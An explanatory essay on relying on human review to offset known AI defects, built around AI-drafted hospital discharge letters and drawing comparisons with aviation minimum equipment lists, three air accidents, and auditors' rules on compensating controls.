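# Human oversight as a compensating control for known AI deficiencies

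## What it means for a person to make up for an AI system's known defect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to check what an AI system produces or does, and to correct or stop it where necessary. Organisations often rely on it to use a system they know is faulty, expecting a person to catch its mistakes. For example, a hospital might use a large language model to draft discharge letters, which tell the patient and their general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should now take. The hospital knows that the model sometimes gets a medication wrong and has not managed to fix this, so a doctor reads and signs each letter before it goes out.

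Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, has used a tool of this kind since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), and the National Health Service plans to extend it across the country. The clinician responsible for the patient must review each document in full, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, told Digital Health News that it had been assured a human would sign off as the final step, but was still worried about the speed of the roll-out. The Royal College of GPs wanted an independent evaluation, with tests in high-pressure settings, to show that the tool is at least as safe as current practice. Everyone in this dispute accepts that a doctor will sign, but they disagree about how much protection the signature provides.

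Medication errors can be hard to notice. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctors had replaced atenolol with metoprolol and had told the patient to stop taking atenolol. One model's version of the discharge instructions didn't mention medication. Another mentioned the new metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop the atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, and a patient relying only on that text could take them together. Suppose the hospital's model occasionally makes this mistake.

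That tendency is a *known deficiency*, a fault or weakness that the developer or deployer has found, before or during use, but not fixed. The doctor's check is a *compensating control*, a safeguard that an organisation relies on to reduce the risk left by a missing or defective safeguard or component. The doctor is the *human overseer*, the person whose task is to check the system's outputs or actions and to correct or stop them. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains with all the safeguards in place, including the doctor's check.

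A compensating control differs from a repair because it leaves the defect in place. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, built a drafting tool at another London trust and asked resident doctors whether they would sign its drafts. The doctors refused 20 of 43 in the first round, and 7 of 39 after the team revised the model's instructions and its selection of notes. (Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire, which offered "yes, with minor changes" only from the second round.) Better instructions are a repair because they change what the model writes. A doctor's signature does not change the model, which still drops the line about atenolol as often as before, and if the doctor signs without reading, the full original risk returns.

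Printing "drafted by AI, may contain errors" at the top of the letter would not be enough either. The GP and the patient would know about the risk but would have to deal with it themselves, though the patient has no access to the ward notes and the GP has no instruction to consult them. The warning might help the signing doctor if it also mentioned the medication list, but the doctor would then be the one compensating for the defect.

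A spare copy of the model is a poor substitute too. Engineers fit a second pump because pumps wear out at different times, but two copies of one model share the same faults. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) evaluated a drafting tool at a Dutch academic hospital. Its settings were fixed to give a single deterministic text for each patient, so a second run on the same notes would have repeated any errors in the first. A doctor tends to fail for different reasons than a model does, which is much of the reason for using one. But if the ward notes never recorded that the atenolol was stopped, a doctor who compares the draft with those notes will miss the error as well. This tendency of two safeguards to fail on the same cases is called *dependence*.

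### What different forms of oversight can prevent

In 2025 a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work on the concept of human oversight. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, record the seminar's definition of oversight as a human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. One working group saw oversight as the last layer of protection, heavily dependent on the other safeguards. At the same meeting the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed forms of human involvement, including approving an output, monitoring a process with the option to step in, and examining an output after someone contests it. She added that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples.

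These arrangements differ in how much harm they can prevent. A doctor who must approve each letter can prevent harm because no letter reaches a patient without a signature. A pharmacist might instead monitor the tool across all the wards, using a screen that shows how many letters leave without a list of stopped medicines, and switch the tool off when the number jumps. This protects later patients, but the letters that caused the jump have already been sent. Whether monitoring can prevent harm depends on how quickly the harm occurs. In the seminar's example of a remote supervisor for a fleet of driverless cars, the cars refer critical situations to the supervisor but make time-critical decisions themselves.

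A senior doctor who rereads fifty letters at the end of the month finds errors only after the letters have been sent. Some can still be corrected by telephone, but others will already have done harm. The rereading does show how often errors get past the signing doctors, and it gives the hospital a reason to repair the model or withdraw it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide these activities into control and oversight, words that regulators and companies often use interchangeably. Control, in their usage, consists of operational measures before or during a system's use, and its aim is to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and its aim is to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight that is supposed to prevent something needs a control to act through: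 the pharmacist's screen is useless without the off switch. On this division the doctor who signs each letter exercises control, and the senior doctor with the fifty letters exercises oversight. (The "control" in "compensating control" comes from auditing and is broader; it includes checks that find errors afterwards.)

Whether a human overseer is part of an AI system or outside it depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can describe as a machine with an inspector outside it or as one system that includes a person. A hospital that regards model and doctor as a single letter-writing system has a reason to test the two together, while one that regards the doctor as an outside inspector may test only the model and assume the doctor's review works. Manheim and Homewood criticize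 the second approach. They argue that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result lends an automated process "a veneer of human oversight", and that saying there is a human in the loop demonstrates nothing by itself. The deployer has to show that the supervision is sufficient for the specific system and risk.

### The justification as an argument

For the discharge letters, the case would run as follows.

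1. The hospital has characterised the defect: it knows what kinds of medication error the model makes, how often, and in which sorts of letter.
2. When a draft contains such an error, the signing doctor will notice the place where it occurs.
3. The doctor can recognise it as an error.
4. The doctor can correct or withhold the letter before anyone acts on it.
5. The doctor, and whoever takes over the task, will go on doing this for as long as the hospital uses the model.
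6. The risk that remains is acceptable.

Therefore the hospital may use the model with the defect unrepaired.

To make up for an AI system's known defect, a person has to notice the problem, recognise it as an error and act on it. Strength in one of these steps does not offset weakness in another. Even an excellent pharmacologist will not stop an error in a medication list they skip.

Compensating for a defect requires knowing what it is. A hospital that knows only that its model "sometimes makes mistakes" cannot tell the doctor where to look or estimate what the doctor will miss. Good knowledge is also harder to get than it seems. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) divides the errors into omissions, where vital information is missing, and commissions, where the text contradicts or invents facts, and calls expert review too slow and expensive for routine use. TechTarget's *Agentic AI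 discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. But these figures come from the overseers themselves, so the 25% does not include omissions they overlooked. The knowledge can also become outdated. In the Dutch hospital, the software vendor chose and maintained the model, and Mehri and colleagues could not configure or replace it. If a vendor substitutes a new version, last year's list of typical errors may no longer apply.

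A doctor reviewing an AI draft can miss an error by overlooking it or by reading it without recognising that it is wrong. A trial in a paediatric emergency department shows why a hospital should examine both by type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors there edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 additions that the record did not support, but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that had tested its doctors only on unsupported additions would have judged their review effective. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, and none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records was seriously consequential. The counts also do not show whether the doctors overlooked the wrong expansions or read them and found them plausible. Highlighting the expansions would help a doctor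 who overlooks them but not one who cannot tell that they are wrong.

The missing atenolol instruction presents both problems. The doctor has to notice that something is absent and, to recognise this as an error, must also know that the patient used to take atenolol and that a colleague stopped it. Carenzo and colleagues point out that a team usually delivers inpatient care, that one clinician can hardly have a complete view of it, and that the evidence is scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries and operation notes, with about 80% of it in free text. A conscientious doctor who reads only the draft may therefore miss the omission.

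Acting in time is the easiest premise to satisfy in this example, because the hospital can hold a letter until the doctor has checked it. The premise fails if the hospital lets the software send drafts automatically when the patient leaves and asks the doctor to review them that evening. Even if the doctor then notices and recognises every error, the patient may already have taken both tablets.

Persistence is hard to establish in advance. The Dutch hospital now requires clinicians to review and edit the drafts, but a trial lasting a few weeks cannot show whether they will still do so after a year of mostly correct letters. The task can also change. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over, and which the operator then starts using to transport children. A similar problem would arise if a hospital introduced the tool on general wards,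 where the signing doctors know their patients, and later extended it to a unit where a locum signs letters for patients they don't know.

Even a perfect measurement of the doctor's performance would not settle what is acceptable. Langer and colleagues note that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. It also requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the letter that a busy doctor writes unaided. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a comparison over 1,294 hospital stays in which twelve doctors judged letters without knowing who or what had written them. They approved 92% of the AI drafts with at most minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians' letters. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that in the same study 26.2% of the AI-written clinical summaries scored 3 or higher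 for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, against 45.1% of the human ones. The Dutch results favored the physicians. Both of Mehri and colleagues' reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's, and both rejected 3.1% of the AI's. Both studies used OpenAI models from 2024, so the rates for current models will probably differ.

A hospital that cites the doctor's signature as its reason for tolerating the defect needs evidence that the doctor notices, recognises, acts and persists. Given results like the London ones, a hospital might argue that if the raw drafts already carry less risk than the doctors' own letters, it need not worry how well the doctors check them. That argument may be reasonable, but it justifies the model on its own merits and doesn't depend on the signature.

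### Four conditions on the overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats risk mitigation as the main purpose of oversight and sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant change to the system or its effects. This is the premise about acting in time. A person has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or the workplace ignores their decision. The doctor has causal power if an unsigned letter stays in the hospital.

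*Epistemic access* means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the risk and the action that would reduce it. This condition covers recognising the error and much of noticing it. It depends partly on the hospital learning about the model's defects and telling the overseer, because a doctor who hasn't been told that the model tends to omit stop instructions has less reason to look for a missing one.

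Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control therefore affects whether a person notices the defect today and whether they will still notice it next year.

An overseer has *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues mention people who hold two conflicting roles, and people who let an output stand because overriding it would require them to file a report. A doctor who must also free the bed by noon is in a similar position. This condition, too, belongs mainly to the premise about persistence.

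Two premises, that the hospital has characterised the defect and that the residual risk is acceptable, have no counterpart among the four conditions. The first is a fact about the hospital, and the second is a judgment about the outcome. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and explicitly leave open how effective oversight must be in a given context. A deployment can therefore be unjustified even when the doctor meets all four conditions reasonably well, because the errors are too frequent or too serious for a reasonably good check. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so a doctor who lacked any of them was not morally responsible for letting the error through, even if that doctor signed the letter.

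Aviation and auditing are useful comparisons. Airlines may fly with equipment they know is broken, under minimum equipment lists that set in advance the conditions for flying with each item broken and the deadline for repairing it. Auditors regularly have to decide whether one check in a company's accounts makes up for the failure of another. Their rules require them to consider how small an error the substitute check would catch and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so.

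## How airlines may fly with broken equipment

An airliner may take off only if it conforms to its type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design, and is in a condition for safe operation. Applied literally, this rule would ground an aircraft for one dead landing light, so regulators let airlines keep a minimum equipment list (MEL) of permitted exceptions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the procedure in an advisory circular, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). (NEF and CDL are related schemes for nonessential furnishings and missing exterior parts.) The circular is not legally binding in itself, but it describes an accepted way to meet the regulations.

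The lists exist because not every flight needs every piece of equipment. An aircraft that will not fly at night can do without a landing light, and one that will stay out of icing conditions can do without its de-icing equipment. Legally, an approved list counts as a change to the aircraft's approved design, but only while the airline meets the list's conditions. If an airline flies with a listed item broken and skips a condition, the aircraft is not airworthy, even if nothing goes wrong on the flight.

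### Who writes the list

The manufacturer proposes a master list, for each type of aircraft, of items that may be inoperative. A board of technical specialists, engineers and government inspectors turns the proposal into the actual master list, with conditions for each item. Each airline then adapts the master list to its own aircraft and the kind of flying it does. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not laxer. An FAA inspector must approve the airline's list, and any later changes before they take effect.

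Anything that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the list. The lists therefore leave out wings, engines, equipment that is essential for safe flight in all conditions, and equipment that an airworthiness directive (a mandatory safety order) requires. A mechanic who finds an unlisted item broken does not have to show that the flight would be dangerous. By default, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone repairs the item or the airline persuades the regulator to list it.

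Permission to postpone a repair is called a deferral, and an airline can use it only until the pilot applies power for take-off. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists. The airline must then repair or formally defer the item before the next take-off.

### Conditions specific enough to check

A master list is written for many airlines, so some of its conditions are deliberately general. Each airline must make them specific in its own list. The FAA is not allowed to approve phrases such as "if alternate procedures are established and used" or "provided procedures do not require its use", so the airline has to write down what the procedures are. For a broken distance-measuring radio, the master list may give only the condition "as required by" the federal regulations. An acceptable entry in the airline's list would be that the flight must remain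 below flight level 240, or roughly 24,000 feet. A dispatcher can plan for that limit, and an inspector can check afterwards whether the flight kept to it.

The condition "may be used provided a clinician reviews the output" would fail this test because it doesn't specify what the clinician must compare the draft with, how long they have, or what happens to an unchecked letter. For the hospital model that sometimes omits a stopped medicine, an aviation-style condition would require the signing doctor to compare the draft's medication list with the drug chart, line by line, before the software releases the letter.

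Two marks in an airline's list show that a broken item requires a procedure. An (M) means a maintenance procedure is required before the flight, such as locking a valve closed. An (O) means an operations procedure is required, which the flight crew usually carries out, although a dispatcher may do part of it. For instance, if a satellite navigation unit is out of action, a dispatcher may file a flight plan that follows the established airways. The FAA reviews both kinds of procedure and can ask for more instructions. The airline remains responsible for the procedures, whoever performs them. The crew must have direct access to the list at all times before take-off, and asking about it by telephone or radio is not enough.

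The operations procedure is aviation's closest equivalent to the doctor's check, because a person makes up for what a component no longer does. But the crew's tasks are usually much narrower than catching mistakes. The crew may have to stay below a set altitude, carry more fuel or leave a switch off, and they can do this without first noticing that anything has gone wrong on that flight.

### Repair deadlines

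Each item has a letter that sets the longest time it may stay broken, not counting the day someone records the fault. Category B allows three days, so if a pilot logs a category B fault on 26 January, the airline must repair it by the end of 29 January.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline may grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | As the item's entry specifies | None |
| B | 3 consecutive calendar days | One, of up to 3 days |
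| C | 10 consecutive calendar days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 consecutive calendar days | None |

An airline that extends a deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the agency can take the privilege away if it sees abuse. The agency must agree to any further extension, and to any extension for categories A and D.

A repair deadline is hard to meet if the parts and mechanics are in different cities, so the airline also needs a management programme with a plan for bringing parts, staff and aircraft together. Supervisors have to review how many deferred items each aircraft carries, why any repair is late and when they expect it to be done.

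### What a proposed item has to answer

An airline that wants permission for a new item must justify it, and the FAA may reject the proposal if the justification is inadequate. The agency asks for sixteen kinds of information. Some are clerical, such as the item's title and number, but three directly address whether anything can compensate for the broken part.

The "transfer of function" is an account of how the lost function will be covered. Another system or the crew may take it over, or the flight may avoid the circumstances that require it. An applicant who cannot say how the function will be covered has not found a compensating control.

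The applicant must identify the "next most critical failure" by assuming that the item is already broken and asking which further failure would do the most harm. An aircraft with two generators can fly on one, but a fault in the remaining generator is then far more serious than it would be if both worked. The applicant also considers whether any emergency procedure needs the item and what the aircraft could still do in an emergency without it.

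The applicant must also describe the added workload for the flight crew and how the airline will reduce the risk from it. A crew can usually manage one extra task, but it may be too much in bad weather or on a short approach, when the missing equipment may also matter most.

A hospital could ask these questions about its discharge-letter model. The signing doctor becomes responsible for making sure the medication list is complete. The next most critical failure is then a lapse by that doctor, and the hospital has to say whether anyone else, perhaps a ward pharmacist, would catch it. The added work is the time it takes to open the chart and compare it with the draft, multiplied by the number of letters in a shift. If the hospital bought the tool to save that time, it has less reason to rely on the doctor to complete the list.

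### Several broken items at once

Entries on a list mostly cover one broken item at a time. If two items are known to interact, the list can allow flight with the first broken only if the second works. For other combinations, the FAA relies on the judgement of the airline's staff. Because a failure in one system can affect another, they should be aware of how several deferrals together affect the safety of a flight, including what would happen if something else failed on the way. The rule sets no maximum number of broken items and gives no method for assessing their combined effect.

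The procedure is otherwise exact, but it handles combinations of defects poorly. Ten permissions to fly with broken equipment may each be sound, yet together give the crew too much to remember or take away an option they would need in an emergency. A deployer of AI who approves a human check for each known defect separately has the same problem, because the same doctor must look for the missing medicines, the wrong abbreviations and the invented findings.

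### One item from defect to dispatch

On 5 August 2024 someone recorded a fault in one of the two air-conditioning units, known as packs, on a Voepass ATR 72-500. Voepass was a Brazilian regional airline, and the ATR 72-500 is a twin-engined propeller aircraft. Each pack supplies conditioned air and helps to pressurise the cabin. Brazil's rules resemble the American ones. CENIPA, the Brazilian air force's accident investigation centre, later reproduced the airline's entry for the pack, item 21-50-01.

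The entry allowed the aircraft to fly with one of the two packs inoperative. It put the item in category C, so the ten days began on 6 August and ran out on 15 August. A placard in the cockpit had to identify the broken unit. Mechanics had no special procedure to follow, but the crew did. They had to leave the broken pack switched off and fly no higher than flight level 170, about 17,000 feet, because a single pack had to maintain the cabin pressure. They also had to adjust the power lever of the engine on the affected side, because its torque would rise.

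The planner also had to calculate the fuel load as if the aircraft were flying at about 10,000 feet, although it would cruise much higher. The extra fuel allowed for the next most critical failure. If the second pack also failed, the crew would have to descend, and propeller aircraft burn more fuel at low altitude. CENIPA found that the airline planned the altitude and fuel for this item correctly.

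A chain like this depends on several people doing what the list requires, and on the fault being the one the list was written for. Three accidents show how it can fail.

### TAM 3054 and the 55 metres

On 17 July 2007 an Airbus A320 of the Brazilian airline TAM failed to stop after landing on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in the middle of São Paulo. It crossed an avenue and hit a cargo building and a petrol station. All 187 people on board and 12 on the ground died. *Accident Investigation* (de Camargo, 2012), written by an investigator at CENIPA, summarises the inquiry.

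The aircraft was flying with one of its two thrust reversers deactivated. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft down by redirecting engine thrust forwards. The list permitted this, and the crew had a procedure for landing without the deactivated reverser. The flight data recorder shows that the same crew followed that procedure precisely on the previous leg, into Porto Alegre.

At Congonhas, however, the recorder shows that the lever for the left engine, whose reverser worked, moved to idle and then to reverse, but the lever for the right engine stayed in the climb position. With that lever still at climb, the aircraft's control logic did not raise the ground spoilers (wing panels that help an aircraft settle and brake), and the automatic brakes did not activate. The right engine kept pushing the aircraft forwards.

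The investigators considered two hypotheses. One was that a mechanical fault between the lever and its sensor made the system register "climb" even though the pilot had moved the lever. Tests on the damaged part could not rule this out, but the manufacturer estimated the probability of such a failure at the moment of landing at less than four in a hundred billion per flight hour.

The other hypothesis, which the investigators judged more likely, is that the captain departed from the procedure in force. That procedure added up to 55 metres to the landing distance on a contaminated runway. An older procedure did not, and some of the airline's pilots told the investigators they would still use it because they considered it better. It required the pilot to bring both thrust levers to idle and then move only one into reverse. The captain may have been worried about a slippery runway, chosen the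 older procedure to save the extra distance, and then mistakenly moved only one lever from the start. The evidence for what he intended is indirect, and he had used the correct procedure earlier that day.

The manufacturer had replaced the older method precisely because pilots had moved only one lever, an error that contributed to accidents at Bacolod in the Philippines and at Taipei. A pilot comparing the two procedures could see what the new one cost but could easily miss what it prevented. The cost was also small. De Camargo gives an estimated stopping distance of 1,332 metres on a wet runway without any reversers, and the runway offered 1,880. (Standing water would have lengthened the first figure, and that may be what the captain feared.)

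People other than the crew could have prevented the accident. The manufacturer offered a warning for a wrongly placed lever, but this aircraft did not have it. Investigators found in simulator tests that the warning would have let the crew recognise and correct the problem in time. By December 2006, the Brazilian regulator had also drafted a rule that would have required all reversers to work for wet landings at Congonhas, but it did not approve the rule until May 2008.

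The landing at Porto Alegre is troubling for anyone who relies on a human check. An auditor watching it would have correctly concluded that the crew knew the procedure and followed it. But a few hours later, under more pressure, the same crew may have done something else for a reason that seemed good to them.

### Spanair 5022 and the fault behind the fault

On 20 August 2008, an MD-82 of the Spanish airline Spanair crashed just after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning should have sounded when they began the take-off, but it did not.

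The aircraft had already returned from the runway once that day because its outside air temperature probe was overheating. The probe's heater was on while the aircraft was on the ground, when it should have been off. Mechanics disconnected the heater and deferred the repair. The equipment list allowed flight without it as long as the aircraft avoided icing conditions, and there were none, so the fault was harmless if it was only a broken heater.

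But the fault may not have been in the heater. On this type of aircraft, one relay helped tell several systems, including the probe heater and the take-off warning, whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. A fault in that relay would explain both the hot probe and the silent warning. Spain's accident investigators could not establish that this happened. If it did, the mechanics had found a symptom of the fault that disabled the crew's last protection against their own mistake, but treated it as a separate, minor defect.

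A mechanic can use an equipment list to check whether an aircraft may fly without a given part, but not to find out whether that part is the cause of the problem. The advice on combining several broken items would not have helped either, because nobody knew there was a second one. In the terms used for the discharge letters, the first premise failed, because the organisation had not characterised the defect. It is also a case of dependence, because a single fault may have affected both the item the mechanics deferred and the safeguard the crew needed.

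### Voepass 2283 and the missing entry

The aircraft with the broken pack crashed on 9 August 2024, four days after the pack failed. It was flying from Cascavel to Guarulhos, near São Paulo, as Voepass flight 2283. It collected ice at 17,000 feet, stalled and fell in a flat spin onto a residential area of Vinhedo, killing all 62 people on board. CENIPA published its final report in July 2026.

The pack had little to do with it. The airframe de-icing system, which uses inflatable boots on the wings to break off ice, was not working either. The airline's list put this system in category B, so the airline could fly without it for three days, provided that the aircraft did not enter known or forecast icing. Forecasters expected severe icing between about 12,000 and 21,000 feet, so this condition would have ruled out the planned cruise at 17,000 feet.

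Nobody applied it because no one had recorded the fault. The evening before the crash, another crew received a fault warning and switched the de-icing system off and on three times. According to interviews, they told the night-shift mechanics but made no entry in the aircraft's technical logbook. The check that night included only a visual inspection of the boots. The fault returned on both flights the next morning, and again no one logged it. The dispatch papers for flight 2283 listed ten deferred items, including passenger seats and cockpit lights, but did not mention the de-icing system.

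The crew knew about the fault because they had flown the previous leg with it. Soon after the warning came back during the climb, the first officer remarked that the fault was not in the logbook and that they would have to fly at about 11,000 feet to avoid the ice. The list would have imposed nearly the same restriction. The recording contains no reply from the captain, and they climbed to 17,000 feet.

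According to CENIPA, the company encouraged a culture of reporting faults by word of mouth so that aircraft would stay in service. A strict list can increase the temptation to do this. A logbook entry starts the time limit for repair and restricts the flight, so people under pressure to keep a schedule have a reason not to make one.

Recording a fault did not guarantee a repair either. The airline repaired de-icing boots only at its main base. When the three days ran out while an aircraft was somewhere else, mechanics sometimes ran a test, recorded the system as working and released the aircraft. When the fault reappeared on a later flight, someone would enter it again and a new three-day period would begin, so each deferral met its deadline on paper. Mechanics also described replacing a broken component with another they knew was faulty, with the same result.

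The aircraft also left in breach of a clearly stated condition. The first officer's windscreen wiper was broken, and the list forbade departure with that fault if the forecast included rain at the destination within an hour of the planned arrival. The forecast for Guarulhos included rain until 16:00 UTC, and the aircraft was due at 16:35. The broken wiper did not contribute directly to the crash, but the breach shows that even a precise condition works only if someone checks it against the forecast.

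Brazil's civil aviation agency had noticed much of this. It issued ten notices about the airline's de-icing systems between 2022 and 2024, and the airline replaced the boots across its fleet in the first half of 2024. The airline accounted for about 0.6% of Brazil's scheduled network but, by CENIPA's count, 82% of the inspection findings among the main airlines in 2023. The agency temporarily grounded individual aircraft, but the airline kept flying.

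A logbook entry alone might not have saved the flight. CENIPA lists many contributing factors without ranking them. The pilots did not carry out the checklists for the failed system or for the loss of speed, and they pulled the nose up when the stall warning sounded. Severe icing was outside the aircraft's certified limits even with every system working. But an entry would have forced someone to choose between a lower route, another aircraft and a repair before 62 people were on board.

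A hospital could develop the same gap without bad intent. Doctors who correct the model's drafts and send them off are doing what the hospital asked. But if they do not report the errors, nobody learns that one kind of mistake has become more common or that a repair has not worked.

### How common such failures are

Accidents attract attention because investigators study them closely, so three accidents are weak evidence of how safe it is to fly with deferred items. More accident reports would not be enough, because calculating a rate also requires a count of all flights that departed with deferred items. Most of those flights presumably landed without incident and produced no report.

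The reports are also incomplete. A search for events involving equipment lists will tend to miss a flight on which the crew never recorded the fault, unless an investigator later reconstructs it, as CENIPA did. Accidents like these three show how the procedure can fail, but not whether it fails once in a thousand deferrals or once in ten million, so an AI developer could not use them as evidence that a similar procedure would be safe.

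### Where an AI defect differs from an aircraft item

Mechanics can restore a broken air-conditioning pack to a known working state because the type certificate defines the aircraft's approved design. Certification can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but it gives everyone the same definition of "repaired". A language model that omits stopped medicines usually has no such reference, because no earlier version of it listed every medicine. A developer can train a better model, but that model is a new design with its own errors.

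The fault in the pack can also be isolated. The crew switches the pack off, puts a placard on it and plans the flight without it. Nobody can switch off a language model's tendency to drop a line while keeping the rest of its writing. The model drops lines in some letters and not in others, and the hospital may not know which features of a case trigger the error. The intermittent warnings on the Voepass aircraft are a closer comparison, and aviation handled those badly. If the relay was at fault, Spanair's mechanics misjudged which parts the fault affected even though they had wiring diagrams, and the developers of a large neural network have nothing comparable to consult.

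Airline pilots are also licensed for the type of aircraft they fly, and an airline that applies for an equipment list has to show the FAA how it trains its staff to use the list. Doctors are highly trained in medicine, but signing a machine's draft is a different skill from writing a letter. A hospital cannot assume that a medical degree has taught doctors which errors its model makes, but it could teach them and let them practise finding those errors. TAM's crew had landed correctly that same day, which is a reason not to expect too much even from good training.

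The repair date is perhaps the largest difference. An equipment list allows a human substitute because the substitution lasts only three days, ten days, or at most a few months in the ordinary categories. Many AI defects have no repair date, and some weaknesses of AI agents have no known complete repair. A check that was meant to be temporary then becomes a permanent part of the system, and the organisation has to judge it as one. It can still set a date on which permission to use the model lapses unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. The renewals need their own record, because renewing permission every few months without new evidence would repeat the practice that CENIPA found at Voepass.

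## How auditors decide whether one control makes up for another

Companies use checks called internal controls to keep errors and fraud out of their published accounts. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. US law requires the management of public companies to assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also report on whether they work. When a control is missing or broken, the auditor has to decide how serious the problem is and whether another control makes up for it.

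The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets the rules for this work in *AS 2201*. The standard has no equivalent of the minimum equipment list, which has an entry for each permitted defect. Auditors judge each defect on its facts, using general tests.

### Grading a deficiency

A misstatement is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure in the accounts. It is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A control has a deficiency if its design or operation doesn't allow employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent misstatements or detect them in time. The most serious kind of deficiency is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls won't prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the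 attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting.

The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. A misstatement can be a "reasonable possibility" even if it is more likely not to happen, and the auditor need not put a percentage on it. To judge the likelihood, auditors consider how exposed an asset is to loss or fraud, how much judgement a figure requires, and whether the control depends on other controls. To estimate the size, they look at the amounts and the volume of transactions exposed to the deficiency. An account can usually be overstated by no more than the recorded amount, but an understatement could be larger.

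A deficiency's severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. If clerks can pay invoices without approval, the deficiency is equally severe whether or not anyone has paid a wrong one. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose model omits stopped medicines could not call the defect minor just because no patient has been harmed so far.

Auditors must also consider deficiencies together. Several minor deficiencies that affect the same account make a misstatement more likely and may together amount to a material weakness. This rule is more definite than the FAA's advice on several broken items because it specifies which defects to group, although it gives no formula for combining them. A hospital could group defects by the part of the letter they affect. For example, it could group a model that omits stopped medicines, a template that hides dose changes, and ward notes that are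 often incomplete, because all three affect the medication list, even though each may look tolerable alone.

An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion on the company's internal control. A significant deficiency doesn't require one, so the company has an interest in persuading the auditor that another control makes a deficiency less severe.

### How precise the second check must be

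Auditors must consider compensating controls when they decide whether a deficiency is a material weakness. But a compensating control reduces the deficiency's severity only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Its *level of precision* is the smallest error it can reliably prevent or detect.

Suppose a company has four branches where clerks pay suppliers' invoices. A supervisor should approve each payment, but the software has no approval step, so a clerk could pay and record the same invoice twice, overstating the branch's expenses. The company says a manager compares each branch's expenses with its forecast every month and investigates any difference above a set threshold. The auditor has set materiality at $1 million for the year.

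A threshold of $1.2 million would fail because a single material error could stay below it. A threshold of $50,000 would also be too high, because small errors can recur. Even if the forecasts were exact, duplicate payments of just under $50,000 could escape notice every month, adding up to almost $600,000 over the year in one branch, or almost $2.4 million if it happened in all four. The most that can escape is the threshold multiplied by the number of months and the number of branches. To keep that below $1 million, the manager would need a threshold of about $20,800 or less.

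Forecasts are never exact, which makes the review less precise. For example, a branch's correct expenses might differ from the forecast by up to $30,000 in a month. If a vacant post reduces its spending by $30,000 and a clerk makes $50,000 of duplicate payments, the manager sees a difference of only $20,000, which is within the normal range.

| Branches | Monthly threshold | Possible forecast error | Most that could escape in a year | Against materiality of $1 million |
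|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | None | $600,000 | Below |
| 4 | $50,000 | None | $2,400,000 | Above |
| 4 | $20,000 | None | $960,000 | Just below |
| 4 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $2,400,000 | Above |

These are worst cases, and the auditor has to judge what is reasonably possible. Independent mistakes by different clerks would be unlikely to reach the maximum in every branch every month. A software fault that duplicated the same supplier's invoices everywhere could come much closer to it.

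The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) describes other factors that affect precision. A review by branch or product line is normally more precise than a review of company totals. A procedure for finding misstatements is generally more precise than one that only explains differences, and a regular check is more precise than an occasional one. The check also has to address the right kind of error. Someone who confirms that customers' debts are recorded at the correct amounts may not notice that some customers are unlikely to pay.

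The purpose of the original control matters too. In a monthly review, the manager discovers a duplicate payment after the money has left. That can be soon enough to correct the accounts before publication, but the review is a poor substitute for an approval meant to stop the money leaving.

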